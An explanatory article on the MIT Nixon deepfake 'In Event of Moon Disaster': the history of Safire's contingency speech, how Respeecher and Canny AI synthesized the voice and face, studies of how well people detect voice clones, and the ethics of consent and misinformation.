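# "In Event of Moon Disaster": the Nixon deepfake by MIT and Respeecher

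## What is "In Event of Moon Disaster", and why was it made?

"In Event of Moon Disaster" is a 2019 short film in which President Richard Nixon, seated in the Oval Office, tells Americans that two Apollo 11 astronauts will die on the moon. Nixon never gave this address, which the White House speechwriter William Safire wrote in July 1969 in case the astronauts could not come home. Francesca Panetta and Halsey Burgund directed the film for the MIT Center for Advanced Virtuality, and two companies used artificial intelligence (AI) to produce Nixon's voice and make his mouth form the words.

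### The contingency speech

An astronaut suggested that the White House prepare for a disaster. In a memoir that Astronomy quotes in *If the Apollo 11 astronauts had died*, Safire recalled that Frank Borman, NASA's liaison with the White House, called him on 13 June 1969 and advised him to think about what the president would do in case of "mishaps". Safire was slow to take the hint, so Borman added, "like what to do for the widows." Roger Launius, a former chief historian of NASA, credits the suggestion to a different astronaut, Bill Anders, according to the Space.com article *If Apollo 11 Had Gone Terribly Wrong*.

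They worried most about the departure from the moon. Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin would go down to the surface in a small lander while Michael Collins waited in orbit, and the lander then had to carry them back up to him. In a 1999 essay that Higgins (2007) quotes in *In Event of Moon Disaster*, Safire called this launch, rather than the landing, the most dangerous part of the trip. If it failed, nobody could reach the two men. The historian James Mann writes in *The speech Richard Nixon would have given 'in event of moon disaster'* that they would have died by slow asphyxiation or perhaps by suicide.

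Two Nixon aides, H. R. Haldeman and Peter Flanigan, told Safire to plan for this. He answered on 18 July 1969, two days before the landing, with a document that the National Archives list as *Memorandum from Speechwriter William Safire to President Nixon* (1969). Safire recommended that Nixon telephone each of the "widows-to-be" and that, once NASA had cut off contact, a clergyman commend the men's souls to "the deepest of the deep", as in a burial at sea. He included a draft speech of about two minutes. Its last line is about people who will look up at the moon and know there is "some corner of another world that is forever mankind".

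Apollo 11 returned safely, so Nixon never delivered the speech. It went unnoticed for almost thirty years, until Mann came across it in the late 1990s while researching a book on America and China, according to the television station KTVB. Mann told the story in the Los Angeles Times, and Safire confirmed it a week later in The New York Times.

### Deepfakes and synthetic media

A deepfake is video or audio that uses deep learning to make a person seem to say or do something they never did. Deep learning trains layered neural networks on large sets of examples. The word "deepfake" combines "deep learning" and "fake". Scientific American, in *A Nixon Deepfake, a 'Moon Disaster' Speech and an Information Ecosystem at Risk*, traces it to a Reddit account of that name that posted pornography with celebrities' faces swapped in. The magazine also cites a 2019 count in which non-consensual pornography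 still made up 96 percent of deepfake videos online.

Synthetic media is the neutral term for images, video or sound that AI has generated or altered, whether or not anyone means to deceive. It includes a new voice for a cancer patient who can no longer speak, which few people would call a fake. Panetta and Burgund call their own work both synthetic media and a deepfake. They use "complete deepfake" for one in which both picture and voice are synthetic. The deepfakes most people had seen by then were face swaps, and the directors wanted to go further.

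Media literacy is the ability to find, interpret and judge media, including whether they are authentic. This is what the makers hoped to strengthen.

### What happens in the film

The film opens with real television footage of Walter Cronkite of CBS reporting on the launch of Apollo 11. NASA archive footage then follows the crew towards the moon. Panetta told Science & Film in *Francesca Panetta and Halsey Burgund on Deepfakes* that the piece "starts very straight".

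After that, the editing becomes misleading. Grossman writes in *Dizzying deep fake video turns an iconic American moment into a horror story* that quick cuts and worried voices make the descent look like a horror film. The lander then seems to crash. The directors created the crash without AI, by reversing real footage of the lander rising from the moon. "Anyone can do that," Panetta told Grossman, and mentioned iMovie.

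The synthetic Nixon appears only at the end, to read Safire's text. For this scene, one company altered the mouth and lower face in a real Nixon broadcast, and another turned an actor's reading into Nixon's voice. The speech lasts about two minutes, so most of the film is archive material, some of it presented misleadingly.

The project deliberately mixed techniques. The MIT Center for Advanced Virtuality's *About the Project* lists them as ranging "from simple deceptive editing to more complex deepfakes technologies". Panetta told Grossman that manipulative editing is potentially the more worrying kind of misinformation because it is so easy. Her example was a 2019 video of Nancy Pelosi, distorted so that she seemed to slur her words. In the Science & Film interview, Burgund described the piece more as a study of how people come to believe manipulations presented alongside true things than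 as a demonstration of the technology. That subject is broader than deepfakes, though the publicity centred on the fake Nixon.

The crash in the film does not quite match Safire's speech, which he wrote for men who had landed safely but could not leave. In his text they are still alive and know that there is no hope of recovery. Panetta and Burgund discussed whether their astronauts should fail to arrive or fail to return, and Panetta said the most likely disaster was that they would stay on the moon. The crash works better on film, and probably few viewers notice the mismatch.

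Sources disagree on the film's length. IDFA's *In Event of Moon Disaster* (2019), the catalogue entry from the Amsterdam documentary festival where the film premiered, gives six minutes. Arts at MIT's *In Event of Moon Disaster* gives seven minutes for the version on the project's website, and ACM SIGGRAPH's *In Event of Moon Disaster*, an archive entry from the computer graphics society, gives 7:47. The directors may have lengthened the film for the website after the festival, but their statement on that website also gives six minutes.

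### The makers and their money

The group behind the film met at an audio technology hackathon sponsored by the headphone maker Bose. Jeff DelViscio, then a science journalism fellow at MIT, told Knight Science Journalism (2020) that he and another fellow, Magnus Bjerg, teamed up there with Panetta and Burgund, and that the four ignored the rules to pitch their own idea to Bose executives. The pitch led to nothing with Bose, but the four kept meeting on Friday afternoons at the Nieman Foundation for Journalism at Harvard. Panetta was a fellow there, and Burgund was a fellow at the MIT Open Documentary Lab.

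The fiftieth anniversary of the moon landing was approaching, and deepfakes were in the news. DelViscio says he and Bjerg pushed the group towards the moon as a subject. He believes he was the one who mentioned Safire's speech, and he says Bjerg proposed deepfaking it. Panetta remembers only that "one of us" brought the speech up. The group also considered streaming the mission's audio for its full eight days, but never did.

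The money came largely from Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, which had called for art and advocacy projects about AI's role in spreading misinformation. Mozilla chose eight, including "In Event of Moon Disaster", for Creative Media Awards totalling $200,000. It described the project as a website that would show real coverage of the landing alongside deepfakes and other false content, and track viewers' attention to learn which held it better. The finished film instead combines real and false material in a single story. The Tribeca Film Festival credits three further funders: the MIT Center for Advanced Virtuality, the Open Documentary Lab and the research programme of DocLab, the Amsterdam festival's digital section.

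Panetta, a former Guardian journalist, made the film as part of her job as the MIT center's creative director for virtual and augmented reality. Burgund, a sound artist and technologist, directed it with her. D. Fox Harrell, a professor of digital media and artificial intelligence who heads the center, supervised the project. Respeecher, a Ukrainian company founded only in February 2018, made the voice, and the Israeli company Canny AI altered the picture. Both companies worked from a performance by the actor Lewis D. Wheeler. The senior writer, Pakinam Amer, another MIT journalism fellow, interviewed deepfake makers, detection companies and disinformation specialists.

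### What they wanted it to do

In MIT News's *MIT art installation aims to empower a more discerning public*, Burgund said the team would make the fake as convincing as current AI allowed. They would then "point to it and say, 'This is fake'", and explain how and why they had made it. Panetta hoped that people would "explore their own susceptibility" and be ready to question what they see and hear. Harrell described a commitment to using AI "not for misinformation, but for truth".

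The directors, Panetta and Burgund, wrote in *Why We Made This Deepfake* that they would have succeeded if someone who found the film believable later looked more critically at a video in their Facebook feed. They also had an artistic aim. Burgund told Science & Film that they saw the piece as a positive use of synthetic media, a technology he considers easy to demonise.

According to MIT News, the team chose the moon landing partly because space appeals to a wide audience and the subject is apolitical, unlike a lot of misinformation. The team also reasoned that the public accepts that the landing took place, so the fake parts would be "starkly obvious". This last reason is weaker than it looks, because someone who knows that Armstrong and Aldrin came home will know that Nixon's announcement is false but may still think he recorded it in advance, as some early viewers did.

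### From a living room in Amsterdam to the web

The film premiered as an installation at the International Documentary Film Festival Amsterdam (IDFA) on 22 November 2019. Visitors sat on vintage furniture in a replica of a 1960s American living room, surrounded by three screens, one of them an old television set. NASA footage played across the screens, and then Nixon appeared on the television.

Visitors could take away a newspaper, written for the exhibit, that explained how the team had made the film, how to spot deepfakes and how researchers were trying to detect them with algorithms. Mock advertisements in period style promoted deepfake technology. Burgund quoted one to XRMust in *Are we not going to be able to ever know*: "Tired of history telling you what happened? Try Deepfake!" He said the fakery was still not clear to everybody.

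A clip of the speech soon spread beyond the festival and got more than 35,000 upvotes on Reddit. Axios, in *In a deepfake, Nixon laments a catastrophe that wasn't*, called the video "stunning" and said it showed both the technology's danger and its promise for art. Artnet News (2019) found it believable and "more than a bit scary". A reviewer for the Center for Media & Social Impact, in *Edgy Interactive at IDFA's DocLab 2019*, considered it relatively simple and probably the most topical work in the exhibition. People who worked on the project wrote some of the coverage. Amer, Harrell and Panetta wrote about it in The Boston Globe, and DelViscio, who worked at Scientific American and had helped edit the film, wrote the magazine's article.

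The Tribeca Film Festival in New York selected the installation for 2020, but the pandemic prevented the showing. The website, which MIT had expected to launch in the spring, opened on 20 July 2020, the 51st anniversary of the moon landing. MIT News, in *Tackling the misinformation epidemic with "In Event of Moon Disaster"*, described it as the project's global digital launch. The site offered the whole film for free, with material on how deepfakes work, how they are used and misused, and what people are doing to combat them. It also had resources for teachers, and MIT later built an open course around the project. Scientific American released a 30-minute documentary, "To Make a Deepfake", at the same time as the website.

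In *Stranding astronauts on the moon*, Panetta and Burgund report over one million views on the website and YouTube. This is their own count, and it doesn't show how many of those viewers went on to read the explanations. The film was the centrepiece of an exhibition on deepfakes at the Museum of the Moving Image in New York from December 2021 to May 2022.

### The prizes

In Amsterdam, the film won the €2,000 Special Jury Award for Creative Technology in the DocLab Competition for Digital Storytelling. Some accounts shorten this to a prize for digital storytelling, but IDFA (2019) gave the competition's main €5,000 award to "The Waiting Room VR" by Victoria Mapplebeck.

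The larger honour was an Emmy, which the US National Academy of Television Arts & Sciences (NATAS) presented on 29 September 2021. The project won Outstanding Interactive Media: Documentary over four other nominees, including a virtual reality project on Auschwitz. According to NATAS's *Nominees Announced for the 42nd Annual News & Documentary Emmy Awards* (2021), that year's awards were for work that premiered in 2020, which fits the website better than the Amsterdam installation. MIT CSAIL's *In Event of Moon Disaster* (2021) describes the winning project as the deepfake video, the website, the installations "and more".

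Respeecher describes the award differently in the timeline on its website, writing that it "got an Emmy award for our work on Richard Nixon's voice". The voice was essential to the winning project, but the academy had separate categories for sound and for technical achievement, and this Emmy was in neither. Respeecher's own case study, *AI Voice Cloning Brings Nixon's Unheard Moon Disaster Speech to Life*, credits the award to the film.

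## How was the synthetic Nixon voice made?

Respeecher made the voice by converting recordings of the actor Lewis D. Wheeler reading the contingency speech in his own voice. This technique, called voice conversion or speech-to-speech synthesis, turns a recording of one speaker into the voice of another while keeping the first speaker's timing and delivery. A text-to-speech system has to generate the delivery from written words. Respeecher's chief executive, Alex Serdiuk, said on the Heroku podcast episode *The Ethical Side of Deep Fakes* that most companies in the field worked from text.

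Emtman (2019), in *Deepfaking Nixon*, writes that the directors also hired a second voice company, VocaliD. This is probably a mistake, because the credits from the MIT Center for Advanced Virtuality list only Respeecher for voice conversion, and Burgund has said only that the team talked to VocaliD.

### Why the directors wanted an actor's performance

In Science Friday's *How To Digitally Recreate Darth Vader's Voice From A War Zone* (2022), Bielievtsov, the company's chief technology officer, explained that conversion keeps the speaker's words, intonation and level of excitement, as well as how much they project or whisper. If Wheeler hesitates before a word, the synthetic Nixon hesitates too. Conversion changes the timbre, which is the quality that makes two people sound different even at the same pitch and loudness. It also changes small habits of pronunciation, such as a peculiar S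 or F.

This let Panetta and Burgund direct how their Nixon delivered the speech. Burgund said in Digital Trends' *An alternate history of the moon landing, brought to you by deepfakes* that they could ask Wheeler to slow down or stress a word, and the result would carry over into the finished speech. They didn't compare this approach with text-to-speech, though. Burgund told Bye that text-to-speech "might have been just as good, we don't know" in the podcast interview *Deep Fake of a Synthesized Nixon Speech that Never Happened*, from the day of the premiere.

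Voice conversion generally has three stages, which *An Overview of Voice Conversion and its Challenges* (2020) lists as feature extraction, feature mapping and waveform generation. Software first measures features of the recording, such as how strong each frequency is from moment to moment. A trained model then changes those measurements to fit the target speaker, and a last step turns them back into sound. Respeecher's technique is proprietary, as Scientific American notes, so how closely it followed this pattern in 2019 is not public. Burgund told Bye that the system essentially "maps the spectrograms", which are charts of those frequencies over time, but he also called it a black box.

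### Recording the parallel data

The model needed parallel data, meaning pairs of recordings in which Wheeler and Nixon say the same words with the same timing. Because the words and timing match, the two recordings differ mostly in voice. Training adjusts the model until it can turn Wheeler's recording into something close to Nixon's.

Nixon died in 1994, so Wheeler had to do all the matching. Respeecher cut about three hours of Nixon's speeches to camera, often at pauses, into clips of one to three seconds. In the studio, the directors played each clip and Wheeler repeated it with the same rhythm and changes in pitch. They moved on when they were happy with his intonation. Some clips "weren't even complete words", Wheeler told Karen Hao of MIT Technology Review, as quoted by FlowingData. He found the work exhausting but interesting. Panetta and Burgund call it "a painful week in the recording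 studio" and say it produced two to three hours of parallel data.

Respeecher needed an actor with an accent similar to Nixon's. The actor would ideally be male, but didn't have to be of the same age or race as Nixon. Panetta, who is British, offered to read the part herself, but the company told her the actor couldn't be British.

Accounts differ on the number of clips. *How We Brought President Nixon Back to Life*, the explainer on the project website, and Hao's report both give "hundreds". The directors' essay gives thousands, and Burgund gave Bye an estimate of 2,000. The larger figure fits the directors' total of two hours better, since 900 clips of three seconds would come to only 45 minutes, while 2,000 would come to 100 minutes. If the total includes both voices, 2,000 clips of about two seconds each would fit it well.

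Accounts differ on which speeches the clips came from, and no published list settles the question. According to the explainer, they came from Nixon's speeches on Vietnam. Hao reports that they came from various speeches, with much of the material from his resignation, because Respeecher wanted the same sombre tone as the contingency speech. Both accounts come from people close to the work, and the clips may well have been a mixture.

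A third disagreement, mostly about wording, is whether Wheeler imitated Nixon. The directors insist that he was not supposed to impersonate Nixon, because he could not have kept it up consistently for three days. He put on a Nixon accent only when everyone needed "comic relief". *President Nixon Never Actually Gave This Apollo 11 Disaster Speech* (Price, 2019) summarises a report by the Boston radio station WBUR that agrees with them, saying Panetta wanted the right intonation and cadence without an impression. Axios, however, wrote of an actor "impersonating Nixon", and Respeecher writes that MIT hired an actor "to impersonate Nixon's speaking style" by drawing out certain words and pausing for solemnity. Respeecher's wording is compatible with the directors' account if "style" means pace and melody, which Wheeler copied while leaving the sound of the voice to the software.

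### One sentence, from page to film

In one sentence of Safire's draft, the two astronauts die for "mankind's most noble goal: the search for truth and understanding". Nixon never spoke this sentence, so Wheeler had no clip of it to repeat. The model had to build it from the sounds in the training clips, which paired Nixon's vowels and consonants in other sentences with Wheeler's.

Wheeler then performed the whole speech, and the team recorded 20 full takes in sound and video. The trained model took the audio of him reading the sentence and produced the same words in Nixon's voice, at the same pace and with any pause Wheeler left after "goal".

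*MIT Creates Nixon Moon Landing Speech Using Deep Fake Technology* (2020), a radio report carried by the Utah station KUER, lets listeners hear the change. It plays Wheeler reading the sentence, then replays it with the synthetic Nixon taking over after "mankind's".

The directors still had to edit the converted sentence. They worked from several versions of the synthetic audio, added background sound and changed the length of phrases to fit the movement of Nixon's lips. Like the voice, the lip movements were based on Wheeler's performance, because Canny AI worked from the video of it.

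### What went wrong with the sound

The main difficulty was the age of the Nixon recordings. Burgund told XRMust that there are plenty of them, but that they were recorded in different situations with different microphones and settings. Respeecher took three weeks to build the audio model, mostly because of the old source material, according to Panetta and Burgund. The synthetic voice sounded muffled at first.

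Respeecher tried several remedies, including transfer learning, which means taking a model already trained on one task or dataset and training it further on another. For a voice with few good recordings, a developer might start with a model trained on many hours of clean speech by other people. *Transfer Learning from Speech Synthesis to Voice Conversion with Non-Parallel Training Data* (2020) applies the idea by reusing what a model has learned from generating speech. The directors say the company's experiments brought "crucial improvements", but they don't explain which version of transfer learning Respeecher used or how much of the improvement came from it.

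Another problem arose in the directors' own studio when, at one point, they recorded the training clips with one microphone and the contingency speech with another. Both microphones were of high quality, but the converted voice came out "vastly degraded", Panetta and Burgund write in *Stranding astronauts on the moon*. They give no technical explanation, but a likely cause is that the model had been fitted to Wheeler's voice as recorded by the first microphone, so recordings from the second were unlike anything in its training data.

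Weeks of hand editing followed, in which the directors adjusted the synthetic voice's frequencies and timing. The credits list them as sound editors alongside a supervising sound editor, Lukas Johnson. Such editing was normal for the technology. Serdiuk told Heroku that many models make mistakes, so the best takes have to be picked out and stitched together. The voice in the film is therefore a poor guide to what the software could produce unaided in 2019. Even after the editing, Bye, who edits audio himself, noticed "a certain hollowness", though he thought an old recording might sound like that anyway.

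### Nixon's face

The video took less time than the voice. Canny AI used a technique called video dialogue replacement, which it mainly sold for matching actors' lips to dubbed dialogue and avoiding reshoots. According to the project's explainer, Canny AI trained a model on many images of faces to capture how parts of the face move together in speech. The model then mapped Wheeler's facial movements onto Nixon's face, frame by frame. Panetta told Bye that the first result, which showed Nixon mouthing the words in Wheeler's voice, came back within a couple of days.

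Almost everything else in the frame is real footage of Nixon announcing his resignation in August 1974. His blinks, head movements and hands are genuine, as are the moments when he looks down at his script or turns a page. Panetta and Burgund say the process also altered his chin, his neck and some of his suit. Burgund told Digital Trends that the principle was to replace "as little as possible".

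Keeping the real gestures made it difficult to choose footage. The directors searched hours of Vietnam speeches for two minutes in which Nixon's movements would suit Wheeler's reading, and they had to shift the new speech back and forth against the old one so that he wouldn't gesture during a pause. They preferred the resignation speech because he looked moved in it. That footage opens with flags on either side of him and then zooms in on his face, but Canny AI had told them that the camera must not move, so they found another clip. About a month later, the company tried the resignation footage anyway, and it worked. Burgund told XRMust that Canny AI's technology had improved significantly in that short time.

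Some published accounts misidentify this footage. Panetta, in *How rewriting history with a deepfake moon landing video*, calls it a speech about Vietnam, and Digital Trends calls it a 1969 broadcast about the successful landing. The directors' joint essay, the project's explainer and the interview with Bye all identify it as Nixon's resignation speech, which is the safer answer because they describe the zoom in detail.

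### How long it took

According to the directors' essay, the six-minute video took three months in total. Burgund told XRMust in 2020 that the deepfake alone took about four months, and that editing the rest of the film took more time. A Scientific American article by a member of the film's team says the process took more than half a year. Grossman reports that the entire project took 14 months.

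Some of these figures measure different things. Fourteen months is roughly the time from the first idea, in spring 2019, to the website's launch in July 2020. The half-year figure may include planning and the search for companies. But three months for the whole video and four for the deepfake alone cannot both be exact, and the directors have not published a production diary. The evidence supports only a rough estimate of a few months for two specialist companies to produce two minutes of synthetic speech.

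### What a voice clone needs now

Respeecher's data requirements fell quickly. Serdiuk told Heroku that a newer system needed an hour of the target voice and an hour of the actor, "no matter what script is there". It therefore didn't need parallel data, which Wheeler had spent a week recording by repeating clips. Training still took about a week. By 2022, Bielievtsov said the company needed only 20 to 30 minutes of the target voice if the recordings were excellent. For historical voices, it still preferred an hour or two, from which it could pick half an hour of good material.

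Researchers have since reduced the amount of recorded speech needed to seconds. Much of their work is now on "zero-shot" conversion, in which a system imitates a voice that was not in its training data. *Zero-VC* (2026) defines this as needing "only a brief reference utterance" from the target speaker. *From A to B to A* (2026) describes a system that learns without parallel data, and tests it with 3, 10, 30 and 60 seconds of the target voice. When the sample was cut to three seconds, the older system it was built on performed much worse, but the new one did not. Wheeler recorded two hours or more, which is at least 120 times as long as the longest of these samples and 2,400 times as long as the shortest.

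Such clones can also be convincing. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) found in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* that listeners thought a cloned voice and the real one belonged to the same person about 80 percent of the time. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) began their listening study, *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, from the fact that AI voices had become more available and affordable.

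In 2019 Panetta and Burgund found it "comforting" that making a high-quality deepfake "still isn't easy". They expected this to change, and cited researchers who thought ordinary people would be able to make perfectly real-looking fakes within six months to a year. Voices, at least, are now much easier to fake, and someone could synthesize Nixon's today without the thousands of clips and three weeks of model building.

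A film-maker who chose voice conversion would still need an actor to give the speech its feeling, and a system that preserved the performance. Developers are still working on such systems. *ProsoCodec* (2026) presents a method for keeping the source speaker's prosody (rhythm, stress and intonation) while preventing the style of the target's sample from carrying over into the result. The old tapes would also be a problem. Burgund told XRMust that noise reduction had not improved as dramatically as deepfake production, and that the age of the source material was the one thing that would not change if they made the film again.

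## Were viewers fooled, and was it right to make the film?

Most people who took a quiz on the film's website thought Nixon's synthetic voice was real, and about half thought the same of his altered face. The makers ran the quiz themselves, and it is weak evidence of how people would react elsewhere. Controlled studies suggest that a clip like this could fool many people who aren't looking for a fake.

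### The website quiz

After the film, visitors to the website got a quiz on what they thought was real and what was fake. In *We made a realistic deepfake, and here's why we're worried*, published in The Boston Globe, Panetta, Amer and Harrell (2020) reported that 49 percent of visitors to the site thought Nixon's face was real and 65 percent thought his voice was. These percentages presumably cover only the visitors who answered, and they didn't say how many did. They wrote that the video had reached nearly a million people within weeks, but many of them may have seen it on other platforms and never taken the quiz.

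The directors, Panetta and Burgund, later described the results a little differently in *Stranding astronauts on the moon*. They write that viewers seemed sure only that the NASA footage was real, and that the other three questions "split the audience in half". They add that over half recognized Nixon's face as synthetic, which fits the earlier 49 percent. But 65 percent for the voice is not an even split. More answers may have come in after October 2020, or the directors may have been speaking loosely.

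The even split on the face is hard to interpret, because people who guess at random also split evenly. It could mean that half of the visitors believed it, or that most didn't know and guessed. Guessing doesn't explain the result for the voice as easily, unless very few people answered.

Two of the questions were also less simple than they look. Canny AI changed mainly Nixon's mouth and lower face, so a visitor who called the face real was partly right. The NASA footage was genuine, but the directors had reversed some of it to stage a crash, so a visitor could correctly call it real without noticing that it had been altered.

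The visitors had chosen to come to a site about deepfakes, many of them probably after reading about the film. According to a commenter in *MIT researchers created a deepfake of Nixon*, a thread on the discussion site Tildes, the deepfake site displayed the question "Can you spot a deepfake?", and clicking "Yes" brought up "Okay hotshot, let's see!" Such visitors were probably more suspicious than someone scrolling through a news feed, so the quiz may understate how many people the film would fool elsewhere. But people who expect a trick may second-guess themselves.

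The quiz's biggest weakness is that it had no control group of viewers who watched a genuine Nixon broadcast and answered the same questions. If 95 percent of that group had called the genuine voice real, the 65 percent who said the same of the synthetic voice would mean that many people had noticed something wrong. If only 65 percent had, the synthetic voice would have been as convincing as the real one.

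In an experiment by Lavan and colleagues, fifty listeners labelled cloned voices as human 58 percent of the time and real voices as human 62 percent of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. The figure for real voices also depended on what else people heard. Another fifty listeners, who heard the same real recordings alongside less convincing AI voices, labelled the real voices as human 81 percent of the time.

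### What viewers said

Some early viewers thought Nixon had recorded the speech in advance but never broadcast it. The mistake is understandable because the White House did prepare the text. One Tildes commenter, noting that such speeches were real, wrote that Nixon "DID make several versions of the speech", though Safire wrote the draft.

Other viewers weren't convinced. The commenter who described the website's opening question called Nixon "twitchy" and his voice "sloppily done", and said that other organisations had produced better audio. Another wrote, "If this is the best MIT can do then I'm not too worried yet." But Mark Feeney, who reviewed a later showing at the MIT Museum for The Boston Globe, found the deepfake "unnervingly realistic", according to MIT News. All of these people knew beforehand that they were watching a fake, so their comments don't show how many viewers would have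 spotted it on their own.

### Controlled studies of fake speech

Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, a group partly based at MIT, soon tested political deepfakes more carefully. *Human Detection of Political Speech Deepfakes across Transcripts, Audio, and Video* (2022) reports five experiments with 2,215 recruited participants. The experiments mostly used 32 speeches by Donald Trump and Joe Biden, half genuine and half fabricated.

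In the first experiment, participants knew half of the speeches were fake. They judged 57 percent correctly from a transcript, 81 percent from sound alone and about 85 percent from video with sound. Video therefore made the fakes easier to catch, although many people assume it makes a false story more believable.

Participants were worse at recognising deepfakes when the researchers improved them. In the second experiment, they recognised 83 percent of the deepfake videos in which a human actor imitated the president, but only 72 percent of those voiced by text-to-speech software. The film's voice fits neither category, because Respeecher used software to convert an actor's reading into Nixon's voice.

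The fourth experiment resembles the film more closely, since the film puts a false voice over mostly real pictures. Groh and colleagues took genuine speeches and replaced some of the voices with an actor's. Participants recognised the actor about 85 percent of the time from sound alone, but only about 75 percent with the real video. The genuine footage of Nixon's eyes, hands and page turns may have made his synthetic voice more believable in the same way.

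These participants all knew they were looking for fakes, but the fifth experiment didn't mention authenticity. The researchers asked 200 people what came to mind after each item, then counted the replies that expressed suspicion. People expressed suspicion about 32 percent of the deepfake videos and 13 percent of the fake sound clips. They were also suspicious of almost 9 percent of the genuine sound clips, so they hardly distinguished the fake clips from the real ones. People may have had doubts they didn't write down, but this experiment is the closest of the five to how people come across a clip online.

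Most participants would have known Trump's and Biden's voices well, but Nixon left office in 1974, and many viewers would know his voice only from archive clips or impressions. Viewers could also attribute anything odd in the sound to the apparent age of the recording. Both factors probably made the film more convincing.

Knowing a person's voice gives listeners only limited protection against being fooled by a clone. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) describes a study in which researchers cloned the voice of a professor whom the participants knew. The participants correctly recognised the clone only 37 percent of the time. The paper also warns that accuracy varies widely between studies, so no single percentage describes how well people detect fake speech.

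Recent commercial voice clones are hard to detect. Barrington and colleagues cloned 220 speakers with a service from ElevenLabs and asked 300 listeners whether individual clips were real or AI-generated. The listeners correctly identified 61 percent of the clones and 67 percent of the real voices. They did better with longer clips and unscripted speech. Nixon's two-minute speech would give listeners much more to judge by than these clips, which averaged about five seconds, but it is scripted. When Lavan and colleagues repeated their own comparison with another 50 people, listeners labelled 70 percent of clones and 72 percent of real voices as human.

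In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) tested 172 people and found no evidence that skill at spotting fake faces carries over to voices. Participants' confidence matched their accuracy for faces but not for voices. This suggests that viewers who felt sure about Nixon's voice had little reason to be, though the study used still pictures and short sentences and may not apply fully to film.

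The film is unlikely to persuade many people that the Apollo 11 mission failed, even if they accept the recording as genuine, because few events are easier to rule out than the death of the crew. WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* reports that participants identified a deepfake of Trump announcing his resignation before the election more often than any other clip, 89 percent of the time. Lucas, one of the researchers, said that people find a deepfake less credible as the event it shows becomes more controversial.

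### Is the film itself misinformation?

People have often asked the directors, Panetta and Burgund, whether their film is misinformation and whether it adds to conspiracy theories about the moon landing. Inverse's *Nixon delivers moon landing disaster speech in MIT deepfake video*, a report on the premiere, mentioned conspiracy theorists in its first sentence. The directors answer with "an emphatic no" in *Why We Made This Deepfake*. They argue that information is not misinformation if an artist or educator presents it as untrue, and that an open demonstration can make people more wary.

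Panetta and Burgund were less certain in their later essay. They write that they wondered throughout the project whether they might trick people by accident, and that they asked themselves whether it is ethical to manipulate people into a false belief and explain afterwards. They also considered whether calling the film "synthetic media" instead of a "deepfake" would make it part of the solution. The misinformation experts they consulted told them that what matters is the intention behind the use of the technology. Those experts included people at Mozilla, which had helped to pay for the film and so wasn't a neutral judge.

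The directors' defence therefore depends on intent and disclosure. They did want viewers to find the fake convincing, at least for a while, but they deny that they meant to leave people deceived, and nothing suggests otherwise. They surrounded the installation with explanations and built a website to take the fake apart. KSL NewsRadio's *MIT uses deepfake tech to show ‘Nixon’ giving moon disaster speech* also quotes a warning that accompanied the speech: "What you are about to see is not real."

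This is a good defence of the installation and the website, but it works less well for copies of the video. A clip of the speech had already spread on Reddit, and Panetta, Amer and Harrell wrote that the video went around social platforms and community sites after the launch. They presented this as a demonstration of how synthetic media and social media work together. It also weakens the defence, because people who saw the speech there may never have seen the newspaper or the website. They would get an explanation only if the video included one or the person sharing it added one.

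No one knows how many people saw the speech without any explanation. Some posts probably identified it as a deepfake, and that may have been why people shared it. But in the fifth experiment by Groh and colleagues, people expressed no suspicion about two-thirds of the deepfake videos. The makers could reasonably have expected some viewers to mistake a clip without any explanation for a real recording.

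The charge about conspiracy theories is weaker. The best-known theory is that NASA faked the landing, but in the film the astronauts travel to the moon and die there. A believer might cite the film as proof that someone can fake moon footage, but software from 2019 isn't evidence that NASA faked footage in 1969. The film could still add to a general distrust of the historical record. Nobody appears to have measured whether it changed anyone's beliefs about Apollo 11.

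A more serious risk is that people will start to reject genuine recordings. Panetta, Amer and Harrell raised this risk themselves, quoting MIT professor David Rand, who worried that people could dismiss video of real wrongdoing as fake. They also cited Winnie Heartstrong, a Republican congressional candidate who tweeted that the images of George Floyd's death came from deepfake technology.

There is some evidence that distrust of real speech is growing. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) compared 35,532 judgments from 1,768 players of an online listening game with results from a similar game in 2021. Players recognised fake speech about as often as before (71 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent), but they recognised real speech only 64 percent of the time, down from 73 percent. The players were volunteers and the two games used different sets of fakes, so the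 change may not reflect the public as a whole.

The Nixon quiz would not have revealed this problem, because a visitor who distrusted everything would have answered correctly about both the face and the voice and missed only the question about NASA's footage. A film that shows how good fakes have become could encourage such distrust even in viewers who read every explanation.

### Consent for a dead president's voice

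Nixon was long dead and could not agree to the film. The directors' essays don't mention asking his family or estate, and it is not publicly known whether anyone asked them.

The principles on Respeecher's website would not have required permission to use Nixon's voice. The company forbids deceptive uses of its technology, and it won't use a voice without permission if this could affect the person's privacy or ability to make a living. It promises never to use the voice of a private person or an actor without permission, but it allows "non-deceptive use of the voices of historical figures and politicians like Richard Nixon".

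This reasoning suits a dead president, who no longer earns a living and whose broadcasts were public, but it leaves out his reputation and his family's feelings. The film gives Nixon a dignified speech that his staff wrote for him, so it probably does him little harm. But the same exception would cover a speech he would have hated, as long as nobody presented it as real.

The company has described its practice more strictly elsewhere. In *Respeecher Endorses the NO FAKES Act*, its public relations manager claims that all the voices it helps to create are "used with consent" (Khimiak, 2024). This can't be literally true of Nixon's voice unless his heirs gave permission and that counts as consent.

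The rules for customers are stricter still. Respeecher's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), last modified on 1 September 2026, is part of their contract and covers their use of the company's software and its online services for voice conversion and text-to-speech. It bars customers from copying the voices of politicians, celebrities or other public figures "for any purpose (including satirical, commercial or otherwise)" unless both the person and Respeecher have authorised it in writing beforehand.

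Read literally, the policy would prevent a customer from making the Nixon film today, because Nixon is dead and cannot authorise it. This is an inference, since the policy doesn't mention dead people or their estates. Respeecher might accept a signature from an estate, apply the rule only to living politicians, or agree different terms for a large production. The company's timeline includes work on the voices of several dead people, including the football coach Vince Lombardi and the actor Jimmy Stewart. The timeline ends in June 2025 and is on the same page as the exception for Nixon, so the company may not have updated its principles to match the newer policy.

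Another clause forbids customers to use the service for content they know, or should know, is false if it is "intended or likely to deceive the public" about something of public interest. Good intentions would therefore not be enough to defend a similar film. Its defenders would also have to show that it was unlikely to deceive people, and a quiz in which 65 percent took the voice for real would not support that claim. Under the policy, customers must also disclose that a deepfake they publish is artificial where the law requires disclosure.

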